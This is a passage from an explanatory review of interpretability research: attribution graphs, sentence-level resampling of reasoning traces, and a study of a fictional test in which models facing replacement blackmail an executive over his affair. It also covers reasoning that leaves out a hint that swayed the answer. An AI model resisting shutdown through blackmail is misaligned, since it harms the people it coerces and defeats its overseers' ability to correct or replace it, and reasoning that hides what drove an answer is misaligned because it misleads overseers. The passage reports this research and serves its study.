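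Ameisen and colleagues saw a related effect with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A graph built from per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, contained a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed these into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another.

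Their broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also disturbed the original model and its error-corrected copy in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects a few layers after a feature than for long chains of effects.

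### The same question in other models

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, also activated Texas features before features for saying "Austin" and had shortcut paths. The replications were not fully independent because Anthropic took part.

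*ADAG* (2026) covers the same question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using groups of ordinary neurons. Steering groups that hardly mattered left the probability of "Austin" at about 97%. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced it to 52.7%, with 22.1% for "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", and 11.8% for "Atlanta". Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. A two-step process should produce this answer if the second step fails and the model outputs the result of the first.

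Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report the largest test in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They wrote 100 questions of this type, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country, and built a graph for each in Gemma-2-2B. A language model, GPT-5 mini, described the features and sorted them into groups. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 graphs. Of the other three, two contained a suitable feature that it had missed, and one contained none.

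The annotating model saw each prompt, so it may have been inclined to find the expected state. Every question needed a middle step, so the 97 doesn't measure false alarms. The interventions make the result more convincing. Setting the group's activity to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made that answer more likely, including on questions the model originally got wrong. These changes are also milder than the negative multiples used on Haiku.

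Patel and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and *ADAG* used neurons, neither of which can write directly to a later MLP's output. The middle steps they found therefore don't depend on the cross-layer design. Together with the Sacramento swap, these findings are good evidence that language models often take this kind of two-step route. They don't show how much of the answer comes from that route and how much from the shortcut.

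### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas sentence was one of the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention causes many of the failures. Because the method keeps attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but left out how the model knew that 1945 was right. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases. *The Circuits Research Landscape* mentions a later extension that accounts for attention, but says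 nobody had yet reproduced it on open models.

Error terms can also end the search, because nothing in the graph leads into them. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware and gave it to Haiku, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could see the features behind the model's refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them.

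Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when a feature's inactivity explains the output. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents a fact about a familiar name, it may be because the "can't answer" features stayed off, but they won't appear in the graph unless a researcher thinks to add them.

The choice of features also affects the account. Graphs of addition problems contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using trigonometry. According to *The Circuits Research Landscape*, transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into separate pieces. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted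 from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found useful features, but the overall picture differed from an earlier analysis of the same behaviour. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

These gaps matter most when someone uses a graph to check a model for dangerous reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because their method could easily miss one.

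### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What receives a score | What it needs first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | heads, layers or neurons | a contrasting prompt | one run per component, no account of meaning |
| Attribution patching | heads, layers or neurons | a contrasting prompt | wrong where the output responds nonlinearly |
| Graph of neurons | neurons | nothing | neurons often mix meanings |
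| Graph with per-layer transcoders | features | trained transcoders | long paths, more influence from errors |
| Graph with cross-layer transcoders | features | more costly training | can skip steps that the model takes |

Patching is the simpler choice when researchers already have a specific hypothesis and a good contrasting prompt. Graphs are more useful for finding hypotheses, which still need testing by intervention. A third option is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen concept from the model's internal values. A probe could show that the model represents Texas, but researchers would still need an intervention to show that the model uses Texas to reach Austin.

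The evidence on explained influence favours cross-layer transcoders over per-layer ones. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give replacement scores of 0.61 for the cross-layer graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph, although the completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78. For another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. Later experiments on GPT-2 in *The Circuits Research Landscape* also favoured cross-layer transcoders, but not dramatically. However, the replacement and completeness scores measure how little the error terms contribute, so a copy that wrongly skips the Texas step could still score well. Building the graph with both kinds of transcoder is a sensible way to check whether a step exists.

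Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. For a model with 9 billion parameters, they estimate about 3,800 hours. Once trained, the transcoder can be used on any number of prompts.

People still have to spend time reading, which several research teams have tried to reduce. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique for forming the groups of features. Patel and colleagues' program costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. Using 15 graphs that people had already annotated, they gave a language model a group's description and asked it to pick out which of ten features belonged to that group. It succeeded 67% of the time with human groups and 83% with automatic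 groups made from the 100 most influential features. This comparison is biased towards the program, which forms its groups from the same kind of written descriptions. When the test used texts that activate the features, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

Automatic grouping is too coarse for some tasks, such as arithmetic, where the program's labels missed structure that researchers already knew about. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to a model that also takes images as input, still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

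A graph also explains only one output token at a time. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) includes a graph for a single "Wait". The model produced it after about 1,100 tokens of reasoning on a competition maths problem, just after correctly finding that the sum was 70. The largest contributors were features that promote words for turning back. Explaining how the model reached 70 would take many such graphs and a way to decide which of the 1,100 tokens mattered.

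## A maths problem: which sentences changed the answer

A circuit graph explains one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) scores whole sentences instead. A sentence usually expresses one complete step, such as a plan or a sum, so its score is easier to interpret than a token's.

Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace. These 20 traces average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They stopped analysing a trace once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, because later sentences could hardly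 change it.

Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled each sentence by its function. About 33% of the sentences were calculations, 20% were recalled facts, 16% were plans and 14% were uncertainty management, which includes backtracking.

### From 20 bits to 19

One problem is to find how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which makes 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

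The trace first reaches the wrong answer, 20, by multiplying five by four in sentence 8 (counting from 0). Sentence 12 proposes checking this by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 proposes working out the decimal value first and then counting the bits.

The model reaches the decimal value, 419,430, in sentence 32. This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the model concludes in sentence 41 that the number has 19 bits. In the next few sentences, it flags the conflict with 20 and repeats the whole calculation. Sentence 66 gives the reason for the difference, "because leading zeros are not counted". The model then goes back and forth for several more sentences before settling on 19.

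Many of these sentences look important. To find out which ones changed the answer, Bogdan and colleagues had the model regenerate the rest of the trace from each point.

### Resampling with and without a sentence

To score sentence 13, the researchers keep sentences 0 to 12 and generate 100 continuations, each of which starts with a new sentence in place of the original. They also generate 100 continuations that keep sentence 13. They then compare the two distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

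D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln[P(a) / Q(a)].

Here P(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the original sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it. If the two distributions are the same, the divergence is 0.

Suppose that 40% of continuations answer 19 without the sentence and 60% answer 20, while with the sentence 90% answer 19 and 10% answer 20. The divergence is then

0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ −0.32 + 1.08 ≈ 0.75.

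Swapping P and Q gives 0.55, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also becomes infinite if some answer occurs without the sentence but never with it. This can easily happen with only 100 samples. The usual remedy is to add a small amount to every count.

A replacement sentence sometimes restates the original, and such a case says little about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only replacements with a different meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median for originals and their replacements. The score is

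importance(Sᵢ) = D[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)],

where Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ its replacement, A the final answer with the original and A′ the final answer without it. They call this counterfactual importance.

The filter can change a score substantially. Suppose that 80 of 100 replacements restate the plan in sentence 13 and 72 of those lead to 19, while only 5 of the 20 different replacements do. With the original sentence, 90% of continuations lead to 19. The unfiltered score compares 77% with 90%, which gives a divergence of 0.07. The filtered score compares 25% with 90%, which gives a divergence of 1.19, but the 25% is based on only 20 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when few different replacements remain, for example fewer than ten.

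In the real trace, the share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance of any sentence. Sentence 12 had already correctly mentioned a possible leading zero, but this did not stop the decline. The paper lists five alternatives to sentence 13. The two that led to a correct answer were proposals to convert the number to decimal or to convert it "step by step". One of the three that failed starts by writing the first 6 as 0110, which leads easily back to 20.

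Sentence 13 shifted this trace from a wrong answer toward 19, but the model could also have reached 19 without that sentence. The model solved every chosen problem in at least a quarter of its attempts from scratch.

### Why forcing an answer favours calculations

Earlier studies often interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues also did this. After each sentence, they added a phrase that introduces the final answer and sampled 100 answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers sampled just before and just after it.

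Calculations score highest on average by this measure, whereas counterfactual importance ranks planning and uncertainty management above calculations and recalled facts. The researchers found the same pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model, on the same ten problems.

These invented figures for a trace like the one about bits show how both results can be right:

| Point in the trace | Share answering 19 if forced to answer now | Share answering 19 if free to continue |
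|---|---|---|
| Before the plan to use decimal | 0% | 40% |
| After the plan | 0% | 90% |
| After the calculation | 95% | 95% |

The plan contains no new information about the number of bits, so a model that must answer immediately after it still answers 20. The calculation supplies that information, so the whole change in the answer appears there. If the model can continue after the plan, it will nearly always do the calculation, so most of the change appears at the plan instead. In the real trace, forcing an answer at sentence 13 gave an accuracy of 0 and missed the turning point.

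Forced answers are therefore useful for finding when the written text first supports the answer, while resampling is better for finding where a different sentence would have changed the answer. Neither measure shows that the calculations are unnecessary, since the plan helps only because the model carries it out.

The filter could have distorted the comparison, because calculations have fewer replacements with a different meaning. But KL divergence estimates tend to be too high when the sample is small, which would raise the scores of calculations, not plans. The averages also don't rule out exceptions, since a calculation that the model often gets wrong could have a large effect on the final answer under resampling.

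### Receiver heads

Resampling treats the model as a black box. The other two methods use its attention heads.

For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues average the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then calculate how much attention each sentence receives from later sentences at least four places away. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. The researchers measure this concentration by kurtosis:

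kurtosis = mean of (x − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (x − x̄)²]²,

where x is the attention a sentence receives and x̄ is the average over sentences. If five of ten sentences share all of a head's attention equally, the kurtosis is 1. If a single sentence receives all of it, the kurtosis is 8.1. Heads with high values are called receiver heads, and a sentence's score is the average attention it gets from them.

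These heads attended most to sentences about planning, uncertainty management and self-checking, and little to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) later used receiver-head scores on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and also found that many of the highest-scoring sentences were planning or self-reflective.

Receiver heads tend to pick out the same sentences. The average correlation between the scores from two of the top 16 heads was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for heads chosen at random, so part of the agreement is common to attention heads in general.

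Switching off heads gave some evidence that receiver heads affect the answer somewhat more than other heads do. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64% of the time. When the researchers switched off 512 of its 1,920 heads, accuracy fell to 28% if those were receiver heads and to 37% if they were other heads from the same layers. The gap was smaller when they switched off 256 heads, with accuracy at 49% and 53%. These results don't show that the sentences receiver heads attend to caused the answer.

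A sentence's position also affects its score. Later sentences share attention with more text, which lowers their scores, but they are closer on average to the sentences that follow, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues saw no sign that this invalidated their findings, but they did not fully correct for it.

### Suppressing attention to one sentence

In the third method, the researchers prevent all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, while leaving the text unchanged. At each later token, they measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without this attention blocked. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens in each later sentence.

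This estimates only a sentence's direct effect, because the text in between stays the same, whereas resampling measures the total effect.

For the bits problem, suppression showed strong links from sentence 12, which proposes rechecking the answer of 20, to the later sentences that report the answer of 19 and explain the difference. It also showed links from the first calculation of 419,430 to the decision to check it and the confirmation that it was right. These links fit a natural reading of the trace. But a model that wasn't trained with sentences hidden may react to the suppression itself, a limitation that Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

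To compare the method with resampling, they needed a resampling score for pairs of sentences:

importance(i → j) = P(j appears | i kept) − P(j appears | i replaced).

Sentence j counts as appearing if a continuation contains a sentence with a similar meaning. In a trace about a 488-page book, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers. It got 89, one too few, because it had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. In the next sentence, the model remarked that the difference seemed large, which raised by 0.32 the probability that it would propose going through each step again. The trace still ended in a wrong answer. A sentence can therefore strongly influence later checking without leading the model to find the mistake.

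### How much the methods agree

| Comparison | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Suppression correlated positively with resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, and receiver heads did so in 18.

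Still, the methods produce mostly different rankings. At a correlation of 0.20, one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variance in the other, and at 0.34 it accounts for about 12%. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two methods with a correlation of 0.20 rank a pair of links in the same order 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.34, they do so about 62% of the time.

Noise could explain some of the gap. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and most of them probably have almost no connection, so chance largely determines their order. But to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.2 on its own, noise in the resampling scores would have to make up about 94% of their variation. Direct and total effects also differ, which fits the better agreement for nearby sentences, where there is less room for indirect effects.

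The correlations therefore support using one method to check a strong link found by another, but not replacing resampling with a method that needs less compute when the full ranking matters. The account of the bits problem is convincing mainly because the strongest results are consistent with each other, but it describes one trace that the researchers chose as an illustration.

### Thirty million tokens for one trace

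Resampling an average trace of 144 sentences requires 14,400 continuations, or 100 per sentence. That is enough because the continuations that keep one sentence can also serve as those that replace the next. If each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original trace, the average length is around 2,100 tokens and the total is about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,200 times the length of the trace.

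Stopping once the answer has settled reduces this total, but a trace ten times as long raises it a hundredfold, to about 3 billion tokens, because there are ten times as many sentences and each continuation is ten times as long.

Suppression requires about 144 passes over the existing text, or 0.6 million tokens, and reading a token takes less time than generating one. Receiver-head scores need one pass once someone has identified the heads. Both methods require access to the model's internals, whereas resampling requires only the ability to continue a partial trace.

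Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tried to learn more from fewer samples. They generated 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. With few samples, the answer distribution seemed to jump at almost every step. With hundreds, it was smooth except at a few sharp turning points, so most of the apparent jumps were sampling noise.

Their program looks for the turning points and pools the answers from neighbouring positions between them. For the reasoning model, 30 samples per sentence with this smoothing were about as accurate as 93 without it. At that rate, analysing the average trace in *Thought Anchors* would take about 9 million tokens instead of 30 million. But smoothing gave no advantage near large turning points, and at the largest ones it was slightly less accurate than the raw data. Measuring a sharp rise like the one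 at sentence 13 may therefore still take many samples. The test also used short continuations, of at most 1,536 tokens.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate the influence of each reasoning step without generating new text. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence or other unit at a time and measures how much this lowers the probability that the model writes each later unit exactly as it did. It then fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. The number of passes through the model grows in proportion to the number of units.

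AttriCoT was compared with the suppression method from *Thought Anchors* on four models and five datasets. The test deleted the units each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of suppression. On logic puzzles the two scored nearly the same, with suppression slightly ahead for one model. The test favours AttriCoT because both delete text. AttriCoT can't replace resampling for finding turning points, since it uses only the text the model actually wrote.

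### Larger models and rarer turning points

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied counterfactual importance to models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. The task was a workplace dilemma rather than a maths problem, and the scores were fairly similar across sentence types. One weakness of the measure is that a removed sentence's content can reappear later in the trace. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation of resampling and suggest concentrating samples on the most useful positions.

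Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to KL divergence as a measure of importance. A sentence that lowers the share of correct answers from 90% to 40% gets a positive score, just like one that raises it from 40% to 90%. A sentence can also score high by moving continuations from one wrong answer to another. They prefer the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

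advantage = P(answer | sentence kept) − P(answer | sentence not yet written).

The answer can be either the correct one or the one the model originally gave. The advantage can be positive or negative, and it includes replacements that mean much the same as the original sentence. In the invented example with 80 similar replacements, the advantage is only 13 percentage points (90% − 77%), because the model would usually have written something like sentence 13 anyway. Counterfactual importance measures the effect only when the model writes something different. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have an advantage of zero if the model always returns to that step after it is replaced.

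Another paper resampled 50 continuations at each step of traces from small Qwen3 models and counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and even fewer with it on. In correct answers without thinking, the steps that were most often consequential were uncertainty management and self-checking. With thinking, they were calculation and uncertainty management. The contrast between planning and calculation in *Thought Anchors* may therefore not hold for every reasoning model, although the two papers divide traces into steps differently.

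The choice of problems also affects how likely researchers are to find a consequential step. Du and colleagues found that traces on easier datasets were less likely to contain one. Bogdan and colleagues selected problems that the model solved only some of the time, where such steps are easiest to find.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, raises another difficulty for claims about breakthroughs. If continuations have a fixed token limit, one that starts late can succeed simply because less work remains. Bulut tested two small models on 89 MATH problems, comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. The partial trace gave a clear advantage that a fresh attempt could not match in only 1 of the 178 combinations of problem and model. Continuing did beat starting again in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, so earlier reasoning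 usually saved tokens rather than making an otherwise unreachable answer possible. This objection is weaker for a jump between neighbouring sentences, because a single sentence hardly changes how much work remains.

Reading the trace does not reliably identify the steps that these measurements show to be consequential. Du and colleagues asked four language models to find those steps from the text alone, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the labels. Training helped, but in correct answers the trained models still reached only 10% to 20% of that maximum. In one geometry trace, two steps begin with "Alternatively" and suggest a possible error. The one about the problem setup had no effect on the answer, while the one about the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the model's final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%.

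## A blackmail test: whether the stated reason drives the act

A stated motive can look like the cause of the action that follows it even when it isn't. In a fictional test that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, language models facing replacement wrote about the need to survive and then blackmailed an employee. *Thought Branches*, by Macar and colleagues, applied resampling to an adapted version of this test to check whether the sentences about survival led to the blackmail.

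The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm that can read the company's emails. The emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 pm, that only Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, can stop this, and that he is having an affair. The session begins seven minutes before the deadline. The instructions tell the model to consider, before deciding on a strategy, what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

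The researchers used four open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and Nemotron Ultra, which is based on Llama 3.1. For each model they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by function, such as self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival"), leverage identification (noticing that the affair makes Kyle vulnerable) and plan generation (proposing to threaten him).

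### Ideas that return after removal

Counterfactual importance, which gave all these types of sentence similar scores, can miss the effect of an idea that comes back after its removal.

Suppose 80 of 100 continuations end in blackmail when a certain plan stays in the trace. When something else replaces the plan, 80 of 100 continuations return to the plan and end in blackmail, and the other 20 do neither. The blackmail rate is 80% either way, so the plan gets an importance score of zero, even though no continuation without the plan ended in blackmail.

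Macar and colleagues therefore remove an idea repeatedly. After replacing the sentence, their program generates the rest of the trace and finds the later sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program counts the idea as having returned and resamples from that point. It repeats this until the idea does not return or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it returns. If an idea returns with the same probability r after each removal, its average resilience is r/(1 − r), ignoring the maximum. A resilience of 1 then corresponds to a 50% chance of returning, and 4 to an 80% chance.

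The revised importance measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, counts only continuations in which the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

The notation is the same as for counterfactual importance, except that Tⱼ is the sentence at position j of the new text. In the example, the measure compares blackmail rates of 0% and 80%, which gives ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 instead of zero.

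Both measures depend on sentence embeddings, which are an imperfect test of meaning. The threshold is the median similarity, and the program takes the best match from everything that follows, so a long continuation may contain a match by chance. This alone could make sentences early in a trace look more resilient. An embedding can also place a statement close to its opposite, so a sentence rejecting survival as a goal might count as a return of the original idea.

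The revised measure is also biased towards plans. A continuation that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end with a threat to him, so a plan to threaten him gets a high score almost by definition. Such a score shows that the model rarely blackmails him without writing the plan down first, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the plan.

### Low scores for self-preservation

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their revised importance was also very low, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that identified leverage or generated plans had higher resilience and importance.

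If half of all continuations end in blackmail, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a change of about 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate, and 0.001 to about 2. Chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 continuations with the same true rate of 50%. Unless the calculation pooled many continuations, scores well below 0.01 suggest that the outcome was often nearly settled when these sentences appeared, so they could have little effect. This is plausible because all the traces had ended in blackmail.

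Two other details support the low scores. The labelling rules counted a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation, which should, if anything, have raised that category's score. When Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, the blackmail rate hardly changed.

These results concern only the sentences about survival, and the motive could still matter without them. The emails about the wipe are in the prompt throughout, so the model can respond to the threat whether or not it writes about survival. If the emails cause the model both to write "My primary goal is survival" and to blackmail Kyle, removing the sentence would change nothing, even though the threat of being wiped caused the blackmail. To test the motive, researchers would have to change the emails, for example by taking out the planned wipe.

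Macar and colleagues call this a null finding. They consider it evidence, though not proof, that self-preservation plays no role, because models usually need to write out their goals and conclusions when a task is too complex to solve in a single pass through the network. That argument is stronger for conclusions than for goals in this test, since the prompt already contains the threat and tells the model to think about its goals. The evidence also comes from a single artificial scenario, and they acknowledge that they did not study self-preservation outside it.

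### Handwritten edits and resampled replacements

Macar and colleagues used the same traces to test a common research method, editing a model's reasoning by hand to see whether its answer changes. They tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, proposed alternatives, suggested a pause or questioned the approach. They also did this in a whistleblowing scenario.

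The sentences came from four sources. Some were handwritten, some came from another model's traces, and some came from the same model's traces in a different context. To get the fourth kind, the researchers had the model continue from the insertion point many times and kept sentences with the intended meaning. They call these resampled sentences on-policy, because the model could plausibly have written them there, and call the other three kinds off-policy.

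Off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in the best cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. An AI agent that was shown each wording's probability under the model also did worse than resampling, so a probable wording isn't enough by itself.

The difference is much less clear in the text immediately after the insertion. The table shows the share of insertions the model ignored and the share after which it substantially changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but carried on as before.

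| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail test, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones, but the new plan wasn't always better. In one trace, the model had noted that the wipe required Kyle's passcode. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", it considered reporting his affair so that the firm would remove him before the wipe. In another trace, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" referred directly to the idea before it, and the model turned to emailing the board about business risks.

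On maths problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. Their finding about handwritten edits therefore applies mainly to decisions like the one in the blackmail test.

The comparison may also favour resampling, because resampling can only produce an expression of doubt where the model has some tendency to doubt, and the outcome may be easier to change at those points.

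In their slides for a 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues propose that a model discards foreign sentences as "not me" or "not relevant". Models show little sign of consciously recognising such sentences. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models detect edits to their own reasoning with only very modest accuracy, and detect edits to other models' reasoning about as well. But a model can drift back to its usual behaviour without identifying the text as foreign. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this resistance and measures it separately from detection.

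This makes earlier studies harder to interpret. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises their main result as large variation between tasks in how much the reasoning determined the answer. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the edit alone can't show whether the written reasoning had no influence or the model rejected the mistake while relying on the rest.

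Researchers still use such edits. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, inserted an error into one step, removed the later steps and let the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. They conclude that written reasoning matters more when a task is difficult for the model.

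The model's rejection of foreign text doesn't easily explain that trend, because Jia and Mu used the same five kinds of text edit on the knowledge questions and the harder tasks, and each kind produced 12 to 24 percentage points more wrong answers on the harder tasks. The trend is therefore more reliable than the individual percentages, which could understate the influence of the model's own sentences. Jia and Mu also point out that agents receive mistaken steps from tools, documents and other agents. Someone studying those situations would want to measure the reaction to foreign text.

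### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question and checking whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it.

Macar and colleagues gave such questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 100 times with a hint favouring a wrong answer and 100 times without. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

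They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of hinted answers rose as they copied more of the trace, usually gradually and without a jump at any one sentence. The copied sentences would have made no difference if the hint had acted only directly on the final answer.

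A gradual rise is hard to detect by scoring single sentences. If the share of hinted answers goes from 20% to 80% over 60 sentences, each sentence adds one percentage point on average. With 100 continuations sampled before each sentence and 100 after, the sampling error of the difference is about 7 points when the share is near 50%. Every sentence could therefore appear unimportant even though the text as a whole changed the answer.

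One sign of the hint's influence was that the word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less frequently when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices about which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. They contrast it with the view that the model first picks the hinted answer and then invents a justification.

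The experiment doesn't fully separate the two views. A justification written to fit answer B could also shift a model that hasn't seen the hint toward B, and the effect could grow as the model reads more of it. Macar and colleagues accept that the reasoning is partly an after-the-fact justification. They add that such hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, which would be surprising if the model simply adopted them.

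*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives more precise terms for this case. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it contains all the information from the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The copied traces largely determined the answer, but they were incomplete because they left out the hint. A person reading one would see an argument that influenced the model, but wouldn't learn why the model argued that way.

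The result also depends on whether the hint stays in the prompt. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model 100 anecdotes whose narrators most readers thought were in the wrong, and added a hint suggesting the opposite. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, compared with 37% without it. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. In one example, the probability of the final answer was close to 100% throughout the reasoning.

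In that experiment, the cue stayed in the prompt for every continuation, so it could influence the answer without acting through any sentence in the reasoning. Copying a trace into a prompt without the hint measures the effect of the text alone. Du and colleagues also used a much stronger cue than most of the professor hints, which may explain why the reasoning had so little effect on the answer.

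### Names on a résumé

In the résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues looked for an influence that models almost never mention. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level IT job. Only the name on each résumé changed, to suggest a Black or White woman or man. The researchers chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied. On average, 46% of the decisions favoured an interview.

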